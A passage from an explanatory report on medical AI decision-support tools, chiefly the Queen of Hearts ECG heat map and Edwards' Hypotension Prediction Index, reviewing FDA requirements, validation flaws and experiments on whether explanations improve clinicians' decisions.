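Doctors have used the software on patients in DIFOCCULT-3, a randomised trial at 18 hospitals in Turkey that began recruiting in October 2024 and has enrolled about 6,000 patients. The trial compares two approaches to heart attacks. In the traditional one, doctors sort patients by whether the ST segment is raised. In the other, they use Queen of Hearts to help decide whether an artery is blocked, whatever the ST segment looks like. The main outcome is death within one year.

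In early results, the second approach reopened arteries up to five hours sooner and improved short-term outcomes, according to Powerful Medical's *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* (2025). Five hours is the largest gain, not the typical one. Some of the gain follows from the design, since the traditional approach lets many patients without a raised ST segment wait, while the second sends some of them straight to the laboratory. Survival is a better test, and in October 2025 the company expected those results in 2026.

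Even a clear survival benefit would not show how much the software contributed, because the two groups differ in the rule for deciding who is urgent as well as in the tool. Doctors who learned to look for blocked arteries might have achieved much of the benefit by reading the ECGs themselves. The trial tests the rule and the software together, which is what a hospital needs before adopting both, but a regulator would learn little from it about what the software must display.

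A smaller trial called TITAN OMI is closer to the American indications. It began recruiting in August 2025 and plans to enrol 500 people who may be having a heart attack but lack the typical ST elevation, to test whether real-time help from Queen of Hearts improves diagnosis and treatment.

### Whether the heat map helps

As the company describes them, none of these studies tests the heat map separately from the alert. In the registry, no treating doctor saw either one. In DIFOCCULT-3, the groups differ in their whole approach to treatment. Hybasek Dzurikova claims that ECGxplain builds trust and shows clinicians why the software flagged a case, but cites no experiment in which some clinicians had the heat map and others did not.

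The company's October 2025 announcement on Business Wire also promoted the visual explanations as helping clinicians "better understand and trust" the findings. More trust helps only when the alert is correct. About 82 people in the registry had no heart attack but would have triggered an alert. If their heat maps shaded a raised ST segment, as they might for a condition that mimics a heart attack, the shading could persuade a doctor to accept an alert they would otherwise have overruled. The heat map would then lead to unnecessary procedures, even though doctors might rate it highly in a survey.

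Researchers could test this without a large trial by showing emergency doctors the same set of ECGs and alerts, including many false alerts, and adding the heat map for a random half of the doctors. The heat map helps if the doctors who see it act on more true alerts but no more false ones, or on fewer false alerts but no fewer true ones. A later section describes similar experiments with other kinds of medical advice.

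Hybasek Dzurikova also presents ECGxplain as a teaching tool, especially for clinicians early in their careers, and this may be its most promising use. A junior doctor who has never noticed an enlarged final hump could learn to spot one from a few dozen shaded examples in which angiography had confirmed the diagnosis. In an emergency, that confirmation isn't available yet, and inexperienced doctors are the least able to notice when the shading marks a harmless variant.

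## The Hypotension Prediction Index: a warning shown with physiological measurements

The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by the hospital-monitor company Edwards Lifesciences, warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is likely to fall soon. The monitor also displays measurements of the patient's circulation that may point to the cause. Anaesthetists already know how to read these measurements, whereas a heat map leaves a doctor to guess what the software found in the shaded part of a trace. The FDA authorised the index through the De Novo route in March 2018, more than five years before it authorised Viz HCM.

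### What the anaesthetist sees

During an operation, anaesthetic drugs widen the blood vessels, the patient may lose blood, and the heart may pump less strongly. Any of these can lower the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. Patients whose mean pressure falls below about 65 mmHg are more likely to have kidney injury or heart damage, or to die, afterwards, although low pressure may partly be a sign of illness rather than its cause.

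The software reads the pressure waveform from a thin tube in the wrist artery and updates its score, a whole number from 0 to 100, every 20 seconds. A high score means the mean pressure will probably drop below 65 mmHg for at least a minute within the next 15 minutes. A score of 100 means the pressure is already low. Above 85, the number flashes red and an alarm sounds. If the score stays above 85 for two readings in a row, the anaesthetist has to acknowledge a pop-up window.

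The labelling, which Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software* reproduces from the FDA's summary, advises users to respond to an alarm by checking the patient's other measurements for a possible cause. Edwards put these on a second screen. They include:

| Measurement | What it is | What an unusual value can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke volume variation | How much the blood pumped per beat changes with each breath from the ventilator | High: the patient may need fluid |
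| Systemic vascular resistance | How strongly the blood vessels resist flow | Low: the vessels have widened, and a drug that narrows them may help |
| dP/dt | The steepest rise in pressure during a beat | Low: the heart may be contracting weakly |
| Dynamic arterial elastance | Variation in pulse pressure divided by variation in stroke volume | Low: fluid may increase blood flow without raising the pressure much |

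### What the measurements explain

Suppose the score is 88 and the stroke volume variation is high. The anaesthetist concludes that the patient is short of fluid and that blood pressure will fall as a result. This may well be right, but it explains the patient's condition, not the score. The monitor calculates stroke volume variation with a separate formula and would display the same value if the score were 20.

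An exact explanation of the score is possible in principle. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, describe the index as a logistic regression on 23 features of the waveform. A model of this type has the form:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₃x₂₃

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight fixed during training. Their product is that feature's contribution to the score, so Edwards could list what raised or lowered a patient's score without the approximations a heat map needs. Edwards keeps the features and weights secret. Anaesthetists might not recognise many of the features anyway, since the developers chose them from 3,022 individual features and about 2.6 million combinations.

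The second screen comes closest to guidance on what to do next, because each likely cause has its own treatment. An anaesthetist who sees low vascular resistance, for example, has a reason to choose a vessel-narrowing drug over fluid. This is arguably more useful in theatre than a list of contributions.

But the measurements are a weak check on whether the alert is right, because they come from the same waveform as the score. A kinked tube or a badly levelled sensor can distort both. Anaesthetised patients also often have at least one unusual value, so an anaesthetist who looks for a cause after a false alert may well find a plausible one. Similarly, a heat map can shade a plausible part of the ECG trace when no artery is blocked.

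### The 2018 order

Edwards tested the software on stored recordings from 52 surgical patients in its own database and 204 at a university hospital. At the alarm threshold of 85, sensitivity was 83.7% in the first group and 65.8% in the second, and specificity was 99.8% and 99.4%. In the first group, 886 of 887 alerts were correct.

The company also ran the software on five pigs and lowered their blood pressure by bleeding them or giving them a drug. Fifteen clinicians tried the monitor in a simulated operating theatre. At least 80% of them gave the desired answer to each question, so up to three could have misunderstood any one point.

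The FDA considered the main risk to be that an anaesthetist would trust a single false reading and give too much fluid or an unneeded drug to raise blood pressure. It expected software errors to cause minor injuries at most, because staff could also see the patient's other vital signs.

The order created a class called "adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator", regulated under 21 CFR 870.2210. Its special controls require the maker to:

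- describe the algorithm fully, along with the sensors, the signal quality checks and the safeguards against user error, and report accuracy "in both percentage and number form";
- justify the algorithm scientifically and validate it on independent data;
- assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output;
- submit clinical data that represent the intended patients, describe and justify any selection criteria, and evaluate how the output correlates with the predicted event;
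- supply labelling with the expected time to the event, guidance for interpretation, the compatible sensors, the expected performance, the characteristics of the test patients and the "key assumptions made during calculation of the output".

The controls for this class do not set a minimum number of test sites, unlike those for the later Viz HCM class, and do not require a monitoring plan beyond the general duty to report problems. They also do not require the second screen or an explanation of individual results.

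The duty to state key assumptions is more promising, because it concerns the calculation itself, and the FDA did not impose it on Viz HCM or Sepsis ImmunoScore. Edwards met this duty with two sentences explaining that the software uses the first ten minutes of monitoring to set a base value and may perform differently during that time. The explanation is useful but omits a much more important assumption about which patients Edwards counted as safe from low blood pressure when it trained and tested the index.

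### Why the accuracy figures looked too good

A specificity of 99.8% is hard to believe because blood pressure during surgery depends on what the surgeon cuts, how much the patient bleeds and which drugs the anaesthetist gives. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, a 2022 editorial in *Anesthesiology*, called such accuracy possible but "arguably unlikely".

Enevoldsen and Vistisen traced the problem to how the training examples were chosen, which the developers had described in their 2018 paper. The developers represented patients heading for low pressure with the waveform 5, 10 or 15 minutes before each episode, whatever the pressure was at that moment. They represented the other patients with the midpoint of a half-hour stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. The data therefore contained no patient whose pressure stayed at 72 mmHg for a while and then recovered.

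An invented data set shows the effect. Suppose researchers sample 1,000 moments from many operations, and low pressure follows 100 of them.

| Mean pressure now (mmHg) | Low pressure follows | It does not follow | It does not follow, after the selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 70–75 | 30 | 120 | 0 |
| 76–84 | 20 | 280 | 280 |
| 85 or more | 10 | 440 | 440 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 720 |

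A plain alarm that sounds whenever the pressure is 75 or lower gives 70 correct alerts and 180 false ones across all 1,000 moments. Its specificity is 80%, and 28% of its alerts are correct. The selection rule deletes all 180 false alerts, so the same alarm then has a specificity of 100% and every alert is correct. It still misses the same 30 episodes, so its sensitivity stays at 70%.

The rule affects the model as well as its test results. If low pressure follows every training example at or below 75 mmHg, the model can do no better in that range than rely on the current pressure alone. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore suspected that the index was little more than the current pressure on a different scale. They could not prove it because the formula is secret, and their demonstration used simulated data. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) repeated the argument in *The hypotension prediction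 index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*.

They also found that most later studies of the index's accuracy probably had the same flaw. One study that avoided it, by Ranucci and colleagues, reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.95 in the original paper. The 0.77 figure is imprecise because the study included only 77 episodes of low pressure.

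The FDA's summary does not define the moments without low pressure in Edwards's validation data, but the near-perfect specificity suggests that the company used the same rule.

### Edwards's reply and the plain pressure alarm

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, answered the criticism with data from 2,022 patients in nine earlier studies. Five of the 14 authors were Edwards employees by then, and most of the others had received fees from the company. The researchers first repeated the original method. They then went through the recordings in time order, took every reading outside an episode of low pressure, and checked whether an episode followed. This second method included the patients in the middle range.

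| AUC, low pressure within | Index, original method | Index, all readings | Current pressure alone, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 minutes | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 minutes | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues concluded that the index predicts low pressure well, with an accuracy similar to the original estimate. This is a fair response to the criticism that the reported AUC was badly inflated. Their finding does not answer the more damaging criticism, because the current pressure, which every such monitor already displays, predicted low pressure as well as the index did or very slightly better.

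They also reported that the current pressure accounts for 77% of the variation in the index, which would leave some room for the other features to affect it. But *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025) cites a study of 100 patients in which the pressure and the index had a rank correlation of 0.99. Both figures can be right if the index rises along a curve as the pressure falls, because a curve lowers the first figure but not the second, which depends only on the order of the values.

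An AUC averages over every possible threshold, but an anaesthetist hears an alarm set at a single threshold. *Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) compared alerts from the index with alerts from a plain blood pressure alarm set at 72 mmHg. Low pressure followed 31.9% of the index alerts and 32.9% of the plain alarm's alerts.

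Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, found almost the same in 91 patients who had 448 episodes between them:

| Alert | Average warning | Episodes missed | Alerts followed by low pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above | 2.4 minutes | 1.1% | 31% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 minutes | 0.8% | 27% |
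| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 1.1% | 56% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | No difference from the index | 0.5% | 50% |

The pop-up window is clearly better than an ordinary pressure alarm because it waits for a second reading and so ignores brief dips. A pressure alarm with the same delay does nearly as well, but Rellum and colleagues point out that monitors do not currently offer one and that nobody has tested one on patients.

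These percentages are uncertain because, if an anaesthetist gives a drug after a pressure alert and the pressure stays up, nobody can tell whether the alert was false or the drug worked. The ECG alerts in earlier sections do not have this problem, since an ultrasound scan can show that an alert for a weak heart was false. Davies and colleagues and Rellum and colleagues had no record of treatments, so they inferred them from sudden rises in pressure and excluded those periods. Any treatment they missed would make a correct alert look false.

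### What happened in operating theatres

An index that only tracks the current pressure could still help patients if it leads to earlier treatment. The trials mostly measured low pressure as a time-weighted average, which combines its depth and duration. If the pressure is 60 mmHg, which is 5 below the limit of 65, for 10 minutes of a 200-minute operation, the average is 5 × 10 ÷ 200 = 0.25 mmHg.

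Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues ran HYPE, a 2020 trial at a single centre in the Netherlands. *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery* (Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, 2020) tested the index in a larger group. Two more small trials followed: *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues, 2021) and *Hypotension Prediction Index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the median time-weighted average in each group.

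| Trial | Patients | With the index | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYPE | 60 | 0.10 mmHg | 0.44 mmHg |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | 0.14 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |
| Tsoumpa and colleagues | 99 | 0.16 mmHg | 0.50 mmHg |
| Lai and colleagues | 60 | 0.02 mmHg | 0.37 mmHg |

The largest of the four trials found no effect, and it also provides the best evidence on whether anaesthetists follow the alerts. When the index exceeded 85, a treatment algorithm used the circulation measurements to suggest fluid, a drug or observation. Clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. Maheshwari and colleagues suggested that the warning came too late, that the algorithm was too complicated, or that clinicians ignored it. The algorithm's complexity matters for explanations in general, because four extra measurements take time to interpret and the labelling gives a median of four minutes between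 a score of 85 to 89 and the fall in pressure.

In the trial by Lai and colleagues, the comparison group received treatment only once the pressure had fallen below 65, while the index group received it earlier, at a score above 85. Any alarm that sounds before the pressure falls to 65 might have produced some of the same benefit, so the result does not show that the index is any better than a pressure alarm set at 72.

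Acting early also has a drawback. In Tsoumpa and colleagues' trial, patients in the index group spent more time with high blood pressure, probably because doctors overtreated them. The FDA had named a similar harm as the main risk in 2018.

The largest published trial, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), measured patients' health outcomes rather than their blood pressure. It randomised patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analysed 917. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the standard-care group. The confidence interval for the risk ratio, 0.54 to 1.49, includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Overall complication rates were similar, at 31.9% and 29.7%.

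In the index group, 89% of patients received drugs to raise blood pressure or strengthen the heartbeat, compared with 77% in the other group, so the index changed treatment. But the researchers didn't record blood pressure during surgery or how often staff followed the protocol, so they can't say whether the index failed to prevent low blood pressure or prevented it without helping the kidneys.

*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025, in a 2026 journal issue) is a meta-analysis of eight trials with 1,534 patients. Patients in the index groups spent about 20 fewer minutes with low blood pressure (confidence interval 8 to 33), but had no clear reduction in kidney injury, complications or deaths. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues rated the blood-pressure results at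 high risk of bias because the anaesthetists who controlled the pressure knew which patients had the index.

None of these trials can show whether the second screen helps. In the 2025 trial, the standard-care group had no access to the index, dP/dt or dynamic arterial elastance, and only the index group followed the treatment protocol. The trial therefore tested the score, the measurements and the protocol together.

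Edwards sponsored a further randomised trial of the index with a treatment protocol. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial* lists it as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled. A Dutch trial will compare the index with a plain pressure alarm, which is the comparison needed to address the dispute. Its protocol, *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026), appeared in February, and the results do not seem to have been published yet.

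### Later clearances

Edwards has since obtained several 510(k) clearances under the 2018 regulation. In July 2021 the FDA cleared a change to the labelling alone, according to documents reproduced by Innolitics. Edwards wanted to add a study in which 406 patients treated with the index had low blood pressure for an average of 12 minutes, compared with 28 minutes in 22,109 patients from 2017. The published report, *Acumen hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, gives 9 and 25 minutes.

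The study had no randomised comparison group, and the earlier patients were sicker. About 19% of them were in the study's most serious risk category, compared with 8% of those treated with the index. By then, two randomised trials of the same question, HYPE and the one by Maheshwari and colleagues, had produced conflicting results.

In June 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared a version that lets clinicians choose the threshold for low pressure, from 55 to 85 mmHg. The core algorithm stayed the same. Edwards updated the validation results in the labelling, but the public summary contains no accuracy figures for the new settings, only a conclusion that they did not reduce safety or effectiveness.

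The Hypertension Prediction Index, cleared in May 2025, warns of high pressure instead. Edwards defines this as a mean pressure above 115 mmHg for at least a minute, or a rise of more than 20% from a current level above 95. The FDA's summary, which Innolitics also reproduces, reports these results at the threshold of 85:

| Sensor | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
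|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube in an artery | 1,813 | 99.7% | 93.7% | 73.5% |
| Finger cuff | 1,351 | 99.6% | 91.6% | 71.3% |

About one alert in four was false. This is more believable than the one false alert in 887 that Edwards reported in 2018, and the much larger test population is an improvement. But the summary includes no comparison with the current pressure, although critics had been asking for one since 2022. Clinicians would notice a patient whose pressure is 112 and rising without an algorithm. The special controls do not require the comparison, and the FDA accepted the new index as substantially equivalent to the old one.

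### What the labelling told a hospital

A hospital that considered buying the first version could have learned the following from the labelling quoted in the FDA's 2018 summary:

| Question | Answer in the labelling |
|---|---|
| What counts as low pressure? | Below 65 mmHg for at least a minute |
| How much warning will staff get? | Typically 4 minutes at a score of 85–89, and 1.3 minutes at 95–99 |
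| How often is an alert correct? | 99.9% of the time in one group and 98.3% in the other |
| Who were the test patients? | Their number, sex, age and body size, but not their race or medical condition |
| How did Edwards choose the moments without low pressure? | No answer |
| Does the index beat an alarm on the current pressure? | No answer |

The figures on warning time were valuable because they showed hospitals that hypotension predicted "within 15 minutes" usually came much sooner. The figures on correct alerts gave percentages and counts, as required, but were seriously misleading. Later studies found that only about three in ten alerts were correct, or a little over half of those shown in the pop-up window.

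The regulation required Edwards to describe and justify its selection criteria in the clinical assessment it gave the FDA, but entitled users only to the "key assumptions". Two outside specialists found the flaw by closely reading the selection rule, which the developers had published in a journal four years earlier. The regulation also required an evaluation of how the output correlates with the predicted event, but this did not guard against the flaw, because current blood pressure also correlates with that event.

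Edwards Lifesciences' marketing material *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* cites a two-centre study as evidence that the index predicts low blood pressure better than mean arterial pressure and several other measurements. This is probably the earlier study by Davies and colleagues, in which the index had an AUC of 0.93 and mean arterial pressure 0.81. Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not work out from the study's methods why these AUCs differed so much. In the company's larger 2024 re-analysis, the difference disappeared.

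Hospitals could have judged that claim better if Edwards had disclosed the accuracy of a plain pressure alarm on the same recordings, which it could have calculated from data it already held, and the contribution of each feature to the score. An anaesthetist in a hurry would gain little from a list of contributions, but if the critics are right, a hospital that reviewed the lists for a few dozen alerts would have noticed that nearly all of the alerts were responses to the current pressure.

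## Experiments that varied the explanation

The trials described so far compared an alert with no alert, or a package of score, measurements and protocol with ordinary care. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to show clinicians the same predictions with and without it, and some of those predictions have to be wrong. If every prediction is right, any display that makes clinicians more likely to agree will look like an improvement.

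A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Advocates of explanations hope they will help clinicians notice when a suggestion is wrong.

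### Liking, following and deciding better

Researchers have measured whether clinicians like an explanation, whether they follow the advice more often because of it, and whether they make better decisions. These outcomes can move in different directions. Suppose software raises 100 alerts, 60 true and 40 false, and doctors see them with no explanation, with one that is merely persuasive, or with one that is informative (the numbers are invented):

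| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts accepted, of 60 | 45 | 54 | 50 |
| False alerts accepted, of 40 | 24 | 32 | 10 |
| Alerts followed, of 100 | 69 | 86 | 60 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 61 | 62 | 80 |

With the persuasive explanation, doctors follow 86 alerts, up from 69, and make one more right decision. With the informative explanation, they follow fewer alerts than before but make 19 more right decisions. Measuring only how often doctors followed the software would therefore lead to choosing the wrong explanation, and relying on a satisfaction survey might do the same.

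A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only five studies that covered clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. It also found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' prior opinions of AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

### EEG patterns explained by similar past cases

The best-known experiment on an explained signal model concerns EEGs from intensive care. Seriously ill patients can have seizures without visible convulsions, and many more have rhythmic or repeating patterns that resemble seizures. When two experts labelled the same sample of these patterns, they agreed only 52% of the time.

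Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a model that sorts a recording into one of six categories by comparing it with past cases:

1. A neural network turns 50 seconds of EEG into a list of 1,275 numbers.
2. The software holds 45 stored recordings from earlier patients, each with its own list. Thirty are typical of one category, and 15 lie between two.
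3. It compares the new list with each stored one by measuring the angle between them. The similarity is 64 times the cosine of that angle, so identical lists score 64 and unrelated ones score 0.
4. Each stored case raises the score of its own category and lowers the others, in proportion to its similarity. The software then converts the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a new recording has a similarity of 50 to a stored seizure and 30 to a stored example of a repeating pattern, and that each similarity is added to the score for its own category and subtracted from the score for the other. The seizure category scores 50 − 30 = 20 and the repeating pattern scores 30 − 50 = −20. The software can show a doctor both past cases and how much each contributed. These contributions add up to the scores that determine the prediction, whereas a heat map is calculated separately after the prediction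 is made.

The explanation covers only the last steps, because the 1,275 numbers come from an ordinary neural network that nobody can interpret. A doctor can see that the software treats two recordings as alike, but not whether it matched them on the height of the waves, their spacing or something else.

Eight people with little EEG expertise, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the software and once without. Their average accuracy was 47% without the software and 71% with it. All eight did better with it, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Three of them had the software in the first round and still did worse without it two weeks later, so practice alone doesn't account for the gain.

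The similar cases may not account for the 24-point gain either. Barnett and colleagues compared the software with no software, so the gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. The screen showed one past case next to a bar chart of the model's probabilities, and a participant could have improved by choosing the tallest bar. Experts also largely agreed on the samples used, and the model probably gets more of those right than it would samples from an ordinary ward. The researchers would have needed a third round with only the bar chart to measure the value of the past cases.

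Some of the same researchers have since applied the idea to the brief abnormal discharges that point to epilepsy. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that finds recordings in its training data similar to a new one and shows how they resemble it in shape and in location on the scalp.

### Low-oxygen warnings and Shapley values

Another way to explain a prediction is to divide it among the inputs with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit within a group. Prenosis does this in its sepsis software.

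The method measures how much the prediction changes when the software receives one input, averaged over every order in which it could receive the inputs. For example, an invented model estimates the risk of low blood oxygen during an operation from two facts: the patient is taking small breaths and has a high body mass index (BMI).

| What the model knows | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10% |
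| Small breaths only | 20% |
| High BMI only | 14% |
| Both | 40% |

Adding the breaths first raises the model's output by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. Adding them after BMI raises it by 26 points, from 14% to 40%. Their Shapley value is the average, 18 points. BMI adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 12 points. The two values sum to 30 points, the gap between 10% and 40%.

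The general formula for input i, in a model f with M inputs, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always ½. With 60 inputs there are more than 10¹⁷ sets, so software estimates the sum from a sample.

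Shapley values guarantee that the contributions add up to the prediction, that an input that never changes the prediction gets zero, and that two inputs with identical effects get equal credit. They don't predict the effect of treatment. In the example, the two facts add a total of 14 points separately but 30 together, and the method splits the extra 16 points equally. An anaesthetist who can enlarge the patient's breaths might read "18 points" as the benefit of doing so. But removing that input lowers the model's estimate by 26 points, and neither number comes from observing what happens to patients when someone changes the ventilator.

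*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a real system of this kind built from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Prescience gives the risk of hypoxemia as a multiple of the normal odds and shows what raised or lowered it. In one example, high BMI multiplies the odds by 1.9, small breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2, for a total of 2.4 times the normal odds.

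Five anaesthetists then judged the risk in recorded operations, each with the software's help for about half of the cases. The table gives their accuracy as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | With Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen at any time, judged before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Low oxygen in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

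Anaesthetists did much better with the software, but the risk and its explanation always appeared together, so this experiment, like the EEG study, can't show how much the explanation contributed. The last column fits poorly with the idea that explanations help doctors catch errors. The anaesthetists could see both the software's reasons and the patient's data, yet they did slightly worse than the software alone. Lundberg and colleagues point out that when an anaesthetist moved away from the software's estimate, the change was more likely to be wrong than right.

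The test moments were better chosen than those in the blood-pressure data that Edwards used. Every patient's oxygen saturation had been at least 95% for the previous ten minutes, whether or not a fall followed, so the current reading was much less useful for predicting a fall. However, the researchers left out the cases that are hard in practice, in which the saturation dipped to 93% or 94% and then recovered.

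Lundberg and colleagues also estimated that Prescience could help American anaesthetists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year. The estimate assumes that anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of episodes and that results from five people working from recorded data would carry over to real operating theatres. Prospective trials would test the second assumption. Nine years later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, describe Shapley values as the dominant method in the field and still list the lack of prospective trials among its critical gaps.

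### Sepsis treatment with and without reasons

Doctors treating severe sepsis have to decide every hour how much fluid and how much of a blood-pressure-raising drug to give. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used this decision to separate the effect of an AI's advice from the effect of its explanation. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For the others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that had mattered most.

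The AI's advice influenced prescriptions, but showing doctors its reasons did not increase the effect. Compared with doctors who saw only the clinical data, those who saw the AI's dose changed the fluid by an average of 90 ml an hour, and those who also saw the reasons changed it by 85 ml an hour. The change in the blood-pressure drug was the same with or without the reasons.

Doctors didn't find the explanations very useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated them 2.2 and senior doctors 2.0, and some commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. A doctor's rating didn't predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice, which is a good reason to distrust surveys as evidence that an explanation works.

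The experiment could not show whether anyone prescribed better, because there is no agreed right dose for these patients. It also does not rule out that a better explanation would have had more effect. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that a ranked list of inputs is a limited explanation, and that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded.

A larger experiment in October 2026 did score the decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but much weaker in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex cases, with one of three types of advice that differed in how much of the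 reasoning they left to the doctor.

Physicians who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for physicians who received less prescriptive advice. Following every simple recommendation would have led to the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions, so the first group rejected or improved a lot of bad advice, unlike the radiologists in the mammography experiment. This wasn't a test of explanations as such, but it counts against the assumption that doctors decide better when software gives them material to reason with instead of an answer.

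A doctor's existing view of the case may also matter. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, another 2026 study of sepsis care, clinicians found AI input irritating when they considered the decision routine. They used it more when they saw several reasonable options, and a note flagging an unusual feature of the patient helped some of them revise their first assessment. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not measure whether decisions improved.

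### Biased chest X-ray models

Heat maps ought to be most useful when they highlight something irrelevant, because a doctor can then see that the prediction has no sound basis. Jabbour and colleagues tested that situation in a 2023 *JAMA* study. The study used chest X-rays, so it applies to ECG and patient-monitoring devices only by analogy.

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a trade magazine, 226 received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received them without. Each clinician read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each saw six AI predictions, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary by the US government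 agency AHRQ.

The researchers deliberately included biased models, whose predictions made clinicians' diagnoses seriously worse. The explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the researchers' own University of Michigan, reports that the explanations did not help clinicians recover from that decline.

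The most damaging result for heat maps as a safeguard is that clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study went along with the prediction even when the shading was in the wrong place. Perhaps they didn't look, didn't know that bone density was irrelevant, or assumed that the software had noticed something they had missed. Correct shading is not a reliable safeguard either, since false heart-attack alerts can come with shading in the right place, as described earlier.

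The study used written case descriptions instead of real patients, and clinicians who will never meet the patient have less reason to check the predictions. However, it was large and randomised, and it deliberately included wrong predictions. Few other studies have all three features.

### Ten sonographers in three stages

Another experiment came even closer to isolating the explanation's effect, though it was small and again used images. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They did this first on their own, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the training data.

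Nicolson and colleagues also defined "appropriate reliance" as moving towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the participant's own, and ignoring it when it is further away.

| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
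| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The estimate cut the average error by about eight days. The explanation cut it by a further 1.4 days, but that could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone went through the stages in the same order. Confidence was the only measure that rose reliably once the explanation appeared.

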